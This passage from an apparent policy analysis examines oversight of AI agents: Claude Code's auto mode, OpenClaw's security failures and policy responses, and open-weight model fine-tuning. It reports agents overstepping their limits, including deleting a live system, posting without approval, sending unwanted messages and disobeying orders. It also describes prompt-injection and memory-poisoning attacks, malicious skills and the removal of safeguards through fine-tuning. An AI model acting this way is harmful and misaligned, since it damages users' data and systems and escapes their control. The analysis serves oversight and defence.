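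People can be much better reviewers in other conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget. Participants who had to approve or reject every action stopped 59.6 percent of the overreach. In a second group, an automatic check let eight harmless actions through and left the other ten to the participants, who stopped 53.9 percent of the overreach. A third group wrote their own rules in advance and stopped about 40 percent, mostly because their rules told the assistant to ask them and they then approved the overreaching actions.

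Yan's participants saw few prompts, all in plain language, and finished in about 11 minutes. Their results aren't directly comparable with those of people reviewing code, but they suggest that shorter sessions and clearer prompts might recover some of the lost attention. Cutting the number of prompts from 18 to 10 did not by itself make participants more careful.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also studied real-world Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. It included only accounts that had agreed to let it analyze their data. A model graded how severe any harm was, from 0 to 10, and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity score of 7 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a company's live database.

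Among the flagged sessions, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained harm at that level or above that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those with auto mode. The rate was higher for manual sessions at every severity level Anthropic tested.

Serious harm was 62 percent lower in auto mode, but auto mode may not have caused the whole difference, because nobody assigned users to a mode at random. In May and June, users, or in some companies their administrators, still had to choose auto mode. Anthropic's *Week 21 · May 18–22, 2026* (2026) shows that it reached the individual Pro plan only partway through this period.

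That choice could explain much of the gap. In March, Anthropic warned that auto mode shouldn't replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure. If people followed this advice, they kept manual approval for work where a mistake could damage a live database. Serious harm would then be more common in manual sessions even if auto mode did nothing to prevent it. But people who dislike interruptions might also give agents riskier work, which would have the opposite effect on the comparison.

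Anthropic's announcement also leaves out how often the safety systems flagged sessions in each mode, so the percentages alone don't show in which mode serious harm was more common overall. If the systems flagged 100 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions, about 6 manual sessions and 7 auto mode sessions would contain serious harm, so auto mode would be slightly worse. If they flagged both modes equally often, auto mode would be much better.

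"Manual approval" is a loose description too, because many users had written broad rules that let commands run without a prompt. Some of the harm in manual sessions may have come from commands that no person reviewed. That would still be evidence against manual mode as people use it, but it wouldn't show that a program reviews commands better than a person who reads them.

### Compared with what?

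Auto mode was originally for people who had turned the prompts off, so the relevant comparison for them is with no review. Auto mode very probably improves on that, since it blocks many dangerous actions that would otherwise run. But the test and the field data measure its improvement over manual approval, and Anthropic published no rate of accidental harm for sessions that bypassed the prompts.

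Anthropic did publish one comparison of auto mode with bypassed sessions, which concerned deliberate attacks. It commissioned Trajectory Labs to test whether instructions planted in web pages and other material could trick an agent into harming its user. None of the attacks worked in auto mode. With the prompts off and no check, they worked only 0.09 percent of the time on average, because the newest models usually resisted them unaided. Auto mode could therefore improve only slightly on bypassing in that test. It may help much more with accidents, which the field data measured.

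In March, Anthropic called auto mode a substantial improvement for people who skip the prompts and "arguably a regression" for people who review every action carefully. To see how both can be true, suppose 100 sessions each contain one dangerous command. Half of the users approve prompts as hastily as Anthropic's testers, a quarter are careful enough to stop 90 percent of dangerous commands, and auto mode misses 17 percent of them, as it did in the March test.

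| Users | Dangerous commands that run before auto mode | Dangerous commands that run with auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| 25 who turned prompts off | 25.0 | 4.25 |
| 50 who approve hastily | 43.2 | 8.5 |
| 25 who review carefully | 2.5 | 4.25 |
| All 100 | 70.7 | 17.0 |

Total harm falls by about three quarters, although the careful users are worse off. The number of dangerous commands would have to more than quadruple to cancel the overall gain. That much growth is unlikely in the short run, but people use agents differently when they don't have to watch them. Anthropic reports that auto mode users on its business plans submit about 25 percent more code changes, and it promotes the mode for tasks that run for hours. These users may also take on riskier work because they feel protected. Wu and colleagues found that developers who gave agents more autonomy didn't compensate by using more safeguards.

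### From exception to default

On March 24, 2026, Anthropic introduced auto mode, an option for people who disliked permission prompts, as a preview for teams. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) presented it as a safer alternative to skipping permissions but still recommended using it in isolated environments. Anthropic released it to all users on July 10 and made it the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on August 14, less than five months after the preview. By December, current versions of Claude Code also started in auto mode for other customers working in a terminal or in the code editor VS Code.

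One interpretation is that Anthropic normalized a risky habit. On this view, so many people ignored the safeguard that the company stopped expecting anyone to use it, then extended the exception to users who had never asked for it. Vonk (2026), a developer who had already switched by choice, notes in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code* that a default also applies to people who never thought about it. Some of them will probably assume that an agent that doesn't ask for permission is safe to leave alone, so the default legitimizes the habit. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in agents that work for longer without stopping.

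Competition could make the habit harder to reverse, because once several companies have removed most prompts, a tool that restores them may seem slow and inconvenient. Cursor, a rival coding tool, has already made a similar automatic check the default for new users. Gomes and McPeak justify it in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* on the same grounds, that people stop reading after enough prompts.

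The other interpretation is that Anthropic responded honestly to evidence that nobody was reading the prompts. Keeping them would have preserved the appearance of human oversight and let the company blame users for approving bad commands. Auto mode at least gives a working check to people who had none. Anthropic also left manual approval available, didn't override settings that users had deliberately chosen, and still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

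The evidence favors the second interpretation for most users. Even early in a session, Anthropic's testers stopped only about one dangerous command in six, so the new default probably removed little protection. The case is weaker for careful reviewers and for people working on critical systems, who might end up using auto mode because it is already on. Anthropic could have kept manual approval as the default and prominently offered auto mode to anyone who turned off the prompts. That would have reached the people at greatest risk, but it would have missed those who kept the prompts on and approved them without reading.

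Another option is to limit what an agent can reach, which doesn't depend on anyone paying attention. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a "sandbox", a set of boundaries the agent can work freely within. Sandboxes take effort to maintain, because users have to configure each new capability and some tasks need access to outside systems. They could still limit the damage from the dangerous commands that auto mode misses.

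Anthropic has not shown how many people who used to bypass the prompts have moved to auto mode. The 25 percent figure predates the new default, so a later count could show whether auto mode is replacing the riskier practice.

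## OpenClaw: bans, guidelines and paid access

Anthropic could replace Claude Code's permission prompts because it writes the software. OpenClaw is open source, so anyone can download it, change it and run it without dealing with a company. When it spread in early 2026, governments, employers and the companies whose models it used had to respond without control over the software. China banned it in some state offices and gave everyone else safety advice, while Anthropic stopped people from running it on flat-rate Claude subscriptions.

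These case reports can show what a rule required, whom it covered and what information it produced. Nobody measured similar groups of users with and without the rule, so the reports can't show what would have happened under a different one.

### What OpenClaw can access

OpenClaw began as a hobby project by the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger, who had an AI write most of the code, according to heise's *AI bot hype in China*. He released it in November 2025. Users send it requests through apps such as WhatsApp or Telegram, for example to clear an inbox or check in for a flight. By mid-March there were about 85,000 active installations in China and 48,900 in the United States, according to the Council on Foreign Relations article *China's platform economy is an AI deployment engine* (2026).

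*Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026), a case study by Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA, describes OpenClaw's default settings. OpenClaw can open any file its user can open, including the access keys that OpenClaw stores. A sandbox can restrict this, but users have to turn it on. OpenClaw may also send files and emails to the company that runs its AI model without the user realizing it.

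The danger comes from combining private data, material from strangers and the ability to send messages. In a *prompt injection* attack, for example, an attacker might email someone a hidden instruction to forward their latest bank statement. An agent that reads the email, can find the statement and can send mail could obey. OpenClaw's long-term memory lets attackers spread such an attack over time. In IMDA's example, two stored instructions look harmless separately but together leak data. One tells the agent to gather all relevant data in one place when it prepares a financial report, and the other tells it to copy any such collection to an outside backup.

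Some failures happen without an attacker. One user said the agent sent hundreds of unwanted messages after getting access to iMessage. A 2026 study of reported OpenClaw failures classified 35.3 percent of the weaknesses as access problems, such as weak authentication or agents exceeding their permissions, and 16.7 percent as prompt injection.

### Exposed installations and malicious add-ons

OpenClaw receives commands through a component called the gateway. Its designers intended the gateway for connections from the same computer, but many users left it open to the internet, often because of unsafe default settings. In February 2026 the security company SecurityScorecard found 40,214 exposed installations, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*. Attackers could have taken full control of the computer in 12,812 cases.

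Press reports say 63 percent of exposed OpenClaw installations are vulnerable, while SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* gives 35.4 percent. The lower figure is closer to the firm's counts of 12,812 vulnerable installations out of 40,214 exposed, or about 32 percent. An exposed installation has not necessarily been compromised. SecurityScorecard linked 549 exposed installations to earlier breaches, but those links don't show that OpenClaw caused the breaches.

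Other counts of exposed installations range from 21,000 to more than 500,000. *ASTELD* (2026) cites the highest count for late March, but it is hard to reconcile with the roughly 134,000 installations active in China and the United States two weeks earlier. The number of installations that attackers could easily take over seems steadier, at about 13,000 in February and more than 15,000 in late March.

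These scans find open gateways without their owners' cooperation, whereas a register relies on people to sign up, and careful users are the most likely to do that. The scans miss installations that aren't reachable from the internet, where a malicious add-on can still do damage.

OpenClaw's add-ons, called *skills*, are files of instructions and code that help the agent perform a particular task. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that anyone with an account more than a week old could publish one on ClawHub, the main marketplace. Attackers published skills with names similar to those of popular ones, and some of these stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets.

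Counts of malicious skills depend heavily on who did the counting:

| Source | Malicious skills | How they were counted |
|---|---|---|
| Koi Security, cited by IMDA | 341 on February 1, 824 by February 16 | The company's own scans of ClawHub |
| *Towards Secure Agent Skills* | At least 1,184 by February 5 | Skills that analysts traced to twelve publishers |
| *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) | 76 | Highly malicious cases that researchers confirmed by hand, without time to check every flagged skill |
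| *MalSkills* (2026) | 400 | Skills in seven marketplaces that researchers confirmed by hand, out of 620 that their software flagged |

The last study suggests that automated scans produce many false alarms and miss real attacks. Its researchers rejected more than a third of what their own software flagged, yet they found 262 previously unreported malicious skills in three marketplaces that already claimed to check for them. None of these counts measures how many people installed the skills, and attackers had inflated some download figures.

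Researchers also filed 470 security advisories about OpenClaw between January 31 and April 15, according to *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026). As with pilots' reports, the number is a poor measure of danger, because more people were looking for flaws. OpenClaw had released more than 100 updates by late April, but the fixes help only users who install the updates.

### China's mixed response

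On March 10, 2026, China's computer emergency center warned that OpenClaw's weak default settings made it easy for attackers to take full control. It also said that improper installation and use had already caused serious security problems (Liao and Chen, *Chinese Regulator Flags Security Risks Posed by OpenClaw*, 2026).

At about the same time, government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, received notices about OpenClaw. The notices weren't public, but people familiar with them described several versions to Bloomberg, whose report The Star published as *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026). Some notices banned staff from installing OpenClaw on office computers or on personal phones that used the company's network. Several organizations had to report existing installations to their superiors for security checks and possible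 removal. Other notices required only approval before use.

The government did not impose a general ban. On March 11, a vulnerability database run by the industry ministry published "six dos and six don'ts" for all users, according to Caixin's *Tech Brief (March 12)* (2026). The full text, in Huanqiu's *工信部:使用“龙虾”“六要六不要”!* (2026), advises people to:

- install the latest official version, not a copy from a third party;
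- keep OpenClaw off the public internet and check regularly for exposure;
- grant only the permissions a task needs, and require confirmation before the agent deletes files, sends data or changes system settings;
- review a skill's code before installing it, and avoid skills that ask for a password;
- stay away from unfamiliar websites and untrusted documents;
- fix known flaws and keep detailed logging turned on.

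In further guidelines on March 22, individuals were told to use a dedicated device or an isolated environment, and cloud companies were asked to assess the security of their services, Cui reports in *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks* (2026).

Much of this advice was sound but hard for ordinary users to follow. Hundreds of people had lined up outside Tencent's Shenzhen headquarters to have engineers install OpenClaw for them. Someone who needs help installing a program probably can't review the code of its add-ons. Confirming each important action also requires people to read the prompts, and most of Anthropic's testers approved even an obviously dangerous command.

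Meanwhile, local governments were paying companies to build on OpenClaw. Shenzhen's Longgang district proposed subsidies of up to 2 million yuan (about $289,000), according to Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines*. Other cities offered cash or free computing. The bans and subsidies don't strictly conflict, since a government can keep a tool away from bank records while encouraging its use elsewhere. But the subsidies probably increased OpenClaw's use and made it look officially approved. CFR notes that local governments were competing to show support for priority technologies, which gave them little reason to wait for safer versions.

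### What the authorities could learn

China's measures differed greatly in how much they told anyone about OpenClaw use.

| Measure | What it asked for | Who would receive information |
|---|---|---|
| Bans in some state offices | No installation | Nobody, unless the office also inspected computers |
| Orders to disclose existing installations | A report, followed by checks and possible removal | Superiors |
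| Approval before use | A request from the prospective user | Whoever granted approval |
| "Six dos and six don'ts" | Safer settings, self-checks and logs | The user |
| Draft guidance for companies, late March | A register of approved agents and scans for others | The employer |
| Existing law on security incidents | A report within four hours of detection | Regulators |

The disclosure orders came closest to revealing hidden use, but they gave users little reason to comply. An employee who relied on OpenClaw could lose it by reporting it, and Bloomberg's account mentions no promise of leniency. By Kaplow and Shavell's reasoning, the employee would report only if they expected an inspection to find the software anyway. Even full compliance would have produced only a list of installations on one date, without continuing oversight of those that people removed. Requiring approval was more useful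 because an office could set conditions and would know whom to contact when it learned of a new flaw.

The public guidelines did not require anyone to report anything to the authorities. Logs can help investigators after an accident, but IMDA points out that OpenClaw by default stores them in a temporary folder that the computer clears at every restart. Someone who left logging on, as advised, but never changed the folder could have no record of what the agent did last week.

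The draft guidance for companies went further. According to the law firm Reed Smith, it recommended that they record each approved agent's setup, responsible person and access, and scan their networks for unapproved "shadow agents". These steps would help employers supervise the agents but would not by themselves inform the government. Regulators would learn mainly about failures, through the existing duty to report security incidents. A company that bans OpenClaw and never checks whether employees are using it could easily miss an incident it would otherwise have to report.

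Later rules took much the same approach. In early May, three national agencies published opinions that encouraged the safe use of agents and described 19 areas of application. The standards committee behind the draft released final guidelines on July 1, according to USITO's *TC260 Released Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guideline*. The guidelines are meant to help people assess, run and retire agents safely under existing laws.

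### Signs of compliance

No public data show how many state employees reported OpenClaw, removed it or moved it to a personal device. Paid uninstallation services appeared on Chinese resale platforms, according to The Online Citizen's *China restricts OpenClaw AI on government devices amid security concerns* (2026). Some people wanted to remove OpenClaw, but they may have been responding to news about security flaws, not to a ban.

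The retailer Tmall reported a 40 percent increase in computer sales in March, as people bought separate machines for their agents. The guidelines recommended this, but a separate computer is also convenient for an agent that runs all day, and some buyers probably bought theirs before the guidelines came out.

Evidence about harm is no better. Self-described "lobster victims", named after the program's mascot, reported that agents had deleted documents or disobeyed orders. Nobody can calculate an accident rate from these reports without knowing how many people used OpenClaw safely and how many accidents went unreported.

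Researchers could still test part of the Chinese response by repeating SecurityScorecard's February scan, which found exposed installations in 76 countries, and checking whether exposure fell faster in China after March 11 than elsewhere. The test would be imperfect because OpenClaw's own updates reached every country and Chinese use was growing unusually fast.

### Bans and substitutes elsewhere

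Evidence about employers' bans outside China is very thin. OpenClaw's creator, Steinberger, told Bloomberg that employees at some American companies might get fired for using OpenClaw, while employees at many Chinese companies might get fired for not using it. This is his impression rather than a count of company policies.

Singapore issued guidance instead of a ban. In May, IMDA advised people to keep OpenClaw away from critical systems and off their main work or personal devices. It also recommended putting approval requirements and the off switch in software that the agent can't change. Instructing the agent to ask first is less reliable, because it may ignore or "forget" the instruction.

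Several companies offered more restricted substitutes. Nvidia introduced NemoClaw, a set of services meant to make OpenClaw safer, and Anthropic released Dispatch, which lets people start tasks on their own computer from a phone, according to Axios' *Welcome to the AI agent arms race*. An enthusiast estimated that Dispatch could do 90 percent of what OpenClaw does while being 90 percent more secure, though neither figure was measured.

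*A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) found that QClaw, Tencent's version of OpenClaw for WeChat users, failed to stop 113 of 205 attacks (55 percent). Attempts to send stolen data out of the system succeeded 80 percent of the time. The testers chose the attacks, so these figures don't measure how often real users are harmed. But an employer that approved QClaw as a substitute just because a large company supplied it could be replacing one unsafe agent with another.

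Companies' in-house agents can also cause serious accidents. At Meta, an agent posted advice on an internal forum without its user's approval. When another employee followed the advice, staff gained access to sensitive company and customer information. At Amazon Web Services, someone set an agent's permissions incorrectly, and the agent deleted and rebuilt a live system, causing a 13-hour outage. Using a different agent avoids OpenClaw's marketplace and default settings, but any agent with broad access can do a lot of damage.

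### Anthropic's terms for outside scaffolds

OpenClaw needs an AI model, and many people used Claude. Anthropic could therefore refuse their requests or charge more for them, a kind of control that no government had.

On April 3, 2026, Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, announced that Claude subscriptions would no longer cover outside agent tools such as OpenClaw, according to Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed*. The change took effect the next day. People could still connect OpenClaw to Claude if they paid for their usage. Anthropic also let subscribers spend a one-time promotional credit on outside products, according to its *Extra usage credit for Pro, Max, and Team plans* (2026).

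Anthropic's reasons were cost and capacity. Subscribers paid $20 to $200 a month, but some used hundreds or thousands of dollars' worth of computing beyond that through their agents, according to VentureBeat (2026). Claude Code saves money by reusing text the model has already processed, while outside tools often made the model process it again.

The terms were the same however safely a user ran OpenClaw. Users who ran it in a well-designed sandbox lost subscription access like everyone else, and anyone who paid the higher price could continue, even if they had left the gateway open to the internet.

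In May, Anthropic announced that subscriptions would cover outside tools again, but with a separate monthly credit. Some accounts date this reversal to April, perhaps because OpenClaw's documentation said that month that Anthropic's staff had allowed use through Claude's command-line program, as KOCPC reported. VentureBeat's report and Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* show that Anthropic announced the credit later.

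The credit would have ranged from $20 to $200 a month depending on the plan, with unused amounts expiring. For example, a subscriber on the $20 plan might run an agent that uses $300 worth of Claude a month at standard rates. Before April, the subscription could cover much of this use. After the April change, the subscriber would pay $320, including the subscription. Under the May plan, the total would be $300, because the credit would cover the first $20 of the agent's use. For heavy users, the May plan was therefore much closer to the April restriction than to the old subscription.

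Anthropic paused the plan on June 15, the day it was due to start, and outside apps continued to draw on ordinary subscription limits, according to Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026). The Decoder's *Anthropic backs off unpopular billing overhaul as price war with OpenAI looms* (2026) suggests commercial reasons for the pause, including possible price cuts by OpenAI and Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public. In October Anthropic added monthly credits for some plans, but these apply to a separate form of access and didn't change the subscription rules.

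The episode shows that a provider can meter a practice it doesn't otherwise control. A higher price could reduce the number of uses per user in the total-harm formula, but it doesn't make each use safer. It also discourages heavy users, who aren't necessarily the reckless ones. A company might run a carefully supervised agent all day, while a careless beginner could install a malicious skill and lose their passwords after very little computing.

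Metering didn't give Anthropic much new information about safety either, because requests from OpenClaw already passed through its servers when people used subscriptions. Separate billing could make it easier to measure how much outside tools were using, but it wouldn't show whether a user's gateway was exposed or which skills were installed.

The April restriction may even have reduced Anthropic's visibility. Axios reported that some users were exploring models they could run on their own computers, where Anthropic would receive no requests. In May, others said they were switching to OpenAI's Codex. These are anecdotes, and Anthropic published no figures on how many people left, paid more or stopped using agents.

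OpenClaw can now use subscription access by sending requests through a copy of Claude Code on the same computer. But OpenClaw still controls approvals for the agent's actions, according to its documentation page *Anthropic*. The safety checks in Claude Code's auto mode may therefore not protect OpenClaw users.

A provider could use prices to encourage safer behavior, for instance by allowing subscriptions only for scaffolds that run in a sandbox and charging everyone else by use. It would then need a way to check the setup on a customer's own computer. If it relied on the customer's word, it would have the same problem as Turkey's building amnesty, which relied on owners' own declarations.

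## Open-weight models and fine-tuning

Anthropic receives the requests when someone runs OpenClaw on Claude, but no outside company receives them when someone runs it on a downloaded open-weight model. The model's developer can't tell whether a copy is running, what it is doing or whether its owner has altered it. An employer that lifts a ban on chatbots can hope that secret users will come forward, but open-weight models are already legal in most of the world and much of their use is still hidden.

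Even a well-known company can use an open-weight model without the public knowing. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its main in-house model on a base model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the base model, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), an article about a congressional report. Bot Mutiny found no allegation that Anysphere had broken a law. The company had no duty to disclose the base model, and its customers had no easy way to identify it.

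Permission therefore can't meet condition 2 by itself. An overseer can learn how a model is used only by requiring information from one of the companies between the developer and the final user.

### Where oversight can attach

| Who | What they can see | What they can do | What they miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model's abilities before release, and the customers of its own paid service | Test the model, change its training, or delay the release | Nearly everything people do with downloaded copies |
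| Model-sharing site | Who uploads a model, how they describe it, and how often people download it | Remove a model or require information about it | What happens after the download |
| Cloud host | Its customers and, if it runs the model for them, their requests | Watch for misuse and suspend customers | Use on private computers |
| Business user | Which model does which task, and with what results | Keep logs, test the model or replace it | Models hidden inside products it buys |

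Developers have the most control over an open-weight model before they release it and very little afterward. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that monitoring, filtering and banning users all require control over access to the model. A license can set rules for people who download the model, but developers struggle to enforce those rules. *Beyond the Binary* cites allegations that people used Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, which the license forbade.

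Moonshot's license for Kimi K3, a model it released in July 2026, imposes commercial obligations on some companies that run the model as a service for others, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*. These companies are relatively easy to find. A developer could use terms like these to learn who its largest commercial users are, but the terms are about revenue rather than safety.

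According to Bot Mutiny, Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of downloads from the leading model-sharing site over a year. Downloads are a poor measure of use, though, because one copy can serve millions of customers, while an automated system may download the same model every day.

A cloud host that runs an open-weight model for paying customers can monitor them in much the same way as the developer of a closed model, which people can reach only through the developer's own service. But monitoring costs money. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* points out that any company with servers can offer open-weight models, and that competition pushes prices toward the cost of computing. A host that monitored its customers thoroughly might lose some of them to one that didn't.

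Businesses that run models themselves know the most about how those models are used. When Congress asked, Airbnb reported that customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models handled about 80,000 customer interactions a day and summarized about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash said it had put 25 Chinese model families to significant use, which it defined as at least $5,000 in computing and serving costs. That threshold left out smaller projects, but DoorDash's answer was still far more detailed than any website or developer could have given.

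An open-weight model can be easier for an employer to oversee than a public chatbot. A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own servers can log every request without sending patient data to an AI company. This makes the model a good candidate for an approved substitute.

Regulators can therefore most easily see how businesses like Airbnb use these models, and least easily see a criminal altering one at home. Most businesses would probably comply with a reporting rule, but the rule could miss most deliberate misuse, much like the register of careful users in the theory section.

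### How many altered models circulate

Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models in July 2025, according to *Beyond the Binary*. That total includes both original models and fine-tuned versions. Casper and colleagues found thousands of models with deliberately disabled safeguards, which are probably only a few percent of the text models on public sites. A single popular one could still do more harm than hundreds that few people download.

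Researchers can make such counts only because people publish the models openly. Banning publication might reduce the number of models, but it would also make the remaining ones harder to count.

Some altered models are less safe by accident. *Beyond the Binary* describes research in which fine-tuning for harmless purposes weakened a model's safeguards, often without standard tests detecting the change. A company that fine-tunes a model for customer service might not know that the model's safeguards are weaker. Oversight could be very useful here, because the company would probably fix the problem if a test revealed it.

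### How far open models trail closed ones

The danger of an altered model depends on what it can do. In July 2026 AISI estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking skills. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

AISI tested models on 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Zhipu released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. AISI also had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. AISI thinks the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

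The simulated networks had no defenders trying to stop the attack, so the results don't show how the models would do against a well-protected company. AISI also says it may have slightly underestimated the open models, because it didn't try to maximize their performance. The models' own safeguards barely interfered with the attacks.

Open models were also cheaper to use. A full attempt on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. V4-Pro was less capable at hacking, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the cost of one with Claude. In the total-harm formula, a low price can increase the number of uses even if each use is less dangerous.

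The gap gives defenders time to use a powerful closed model to find and fix flaws before attackers get an open model with similar skills. AISI warned that its results didn't show how soon open models would match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models that had made unusually large advances in April.

By September, one open model had apparently caught up with Mythos Preview, at least in the important skill of building complete cyberattack tools without human help. A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party cites an American AI developer's finding that Zhipu's newest model could do this at a level comparable to Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Mythos Preview's developer had considered it too dangerous for general release.

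The committees conclude that in critical areas Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind. But a five-month gap is within the range AISI had already measured, so the gap may not have narrowed since July. The skills open models are now gaining, however, are much more dangerous than those they gained a year ago.

A single estimate also hides differences between models. Kimi K3 came close to the best American models in general ability but was far behind them at exploiting software flaws, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

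### What happened after Civitai's ban

In May 2025, Civitai, a site for sharing AI image models, banned models fine-tuned to produce images of a particular real person. People have used such models to make sexual images without that person's consent. By July, users had copied more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, according to the technology news site 404 Media.

This is a clear case of displacement, because the same files moved to a different site. The ban may still have reduced use, since some casual users probably didn't follow the models there. A better test of its effect would compare how often people downloaded the models before and after the ban.

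The case is also weak evidence of what would happen if every large site had the same rule. Civitai changed only its own policy, so users could move to another well-known site that was free and easy to search. A rule covering both sites would leave users with less convenient places, such as private chat groups. Fewer people would probably find the models there, but nobody could count them. The EU's ban on nudification apps, which the next section discusses, targets a harmful use rather than the sharing of models.

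### The American decision to monitor

In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, studied whether the government should restrict open-weight models that were useful for both civilian and dangerous purposes. *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, a chapter of NTIA's report, compares three options: restricting the release of weights, monitoring the models and preparing to act, or leaving developers alone and perhaps subsidizing them.

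Under the monitoring approach NTIA chose, the government would collect evidence about the risks and impose restrictions later if the evidence justified them. NTIA acknowledged that restrictions could keep dangerous tools from some criminals and hostile governments. But they would also obstruct safety research, and other countries could continue releasing similar models. A restriction based on model size could also miss serious harms. People were already making sexual images of children, and of adults without consent, with models far smaller than those NTIA had been asked to study.

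This kind of monitoring, such as AISI's hacking tests, differs from visibility as defined earlier because it shows what models can do but not who uses them or how. Openness helps with such tests because outside researchers can examine the weights without asking the developer. But a government that learns a published model is dangerous can do little about the copies people already have.

NTIA also warned that monitoring would be expensive and might require companies to disclose confidential information. In January 2025, President Trump rescinded the executive order that called for NTIA's report.

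### When a fine-tuner takes on a developer's duties in Europe

Under the EU's AI Act, companies that provide general-purpose AI models have duties such as documenting how they trained them. Regulators had to decide when someone who fine-tunes a model also becomes a provider. If every change counted, a small clinic adapting a model to handle its forms might face rules written for large AI companies.

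Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a fine-tuner becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into training the original model. If the fine-tuner can't find out or estimate that figure, the threshold is a third of 10²³ calculations for an ordinary general-purpose model, or a third of 10²⁵ for one that the law treats as posing systemic risk.

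This threshold exempts nearly all ordinary fine-tuners, but also the dangerous ones. According to Bot Mutiny, the House committees cite a test in which Zhipu's newest model went from refusing about 95 percent of harmful requests to refusing between 3 and 6 percent, after changes by testers that cost an estimated $4,400. If the original training used $30 million worth of computing, the threshold would be about $10 million, more than 2,000 times what the testers spent.

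The amount of computing used to fine-tune a model measures the size of the change better than its danger. But lowering the threshold would mainly add hospitals and small companies to the register, not people who deliberately disable safeguards.

The EU relies more on the original developer. According to *Beyond the Binary*, its voluntary code of practice encourages developers to add safeguards before releasing an open-weight model and to tell fine-tuners about the risks, because monitoring the model after release is difficult. This avoids the problem in Laufer and colleagues' fine-tuning game, where a rule that binds only the fine-tuner can lead the developer to do less on safety.

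### The American dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot introduced Kimi K3 in July 2026 and published its weights later that month. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was the largest open-weight model at the time, and its performance surprised many people in Silicon Valley. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the White House could impose sanctions on Chinese companies that release such models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of copying abilities from Anthropic's model Fable through *distillation*, which means training one model on another's answers.

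American companies that depended on Chinese models objected to a complete ban. On July 22, 179 startups warned in a letter that it would put many of them out of business, according to Huxiu's *中国开放权重与美国AI产业* (2026). Nearly half of the startup products surveyed were reportedly built directly on Chinese open-weight models. The startups had an interest in emphasizing the damage, but a ban would clearly have affected a lot of lawful use.

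Two days later, Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) appeared, also signed by Nvidia, Meta and many other companies. By August 3 it had more than 270 signatories, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026). The letter concedes that developers lose control of the weights after release and that altered versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". But it opposes prohibition, arguing that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use and that open models let more people find and fix weaknesses.

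Anthropic was the most prominent AI company that didn't sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). A few days later, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company opposes a ban on open-weight models but wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Amodei doubts that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. For example, he argues that an attacker might use a capable model to quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years.

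Both camps had something to gain. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and DoorDash, which signed the letter, uses Chinese open models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that critics of the closed-model companies, including the Trump adviser David Sacks, warned that safety rules could protect those companies from competition. These interests are a reason to check both arguments, but they don't show which one is right.

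The government did not impose a general ban. In September, Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). In November, the two House committees made 12 recommendations. According to Smalley's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026), they want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure and create standards for disclosing a model's origin. They also propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product.

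### Bans on business use

The case for banning Chinese models depends on which harm the ban is meant to prevent. Amodei argues that stopping American businesses from using these models would not help prevent cyberattacks or biological weapons, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones planning them.

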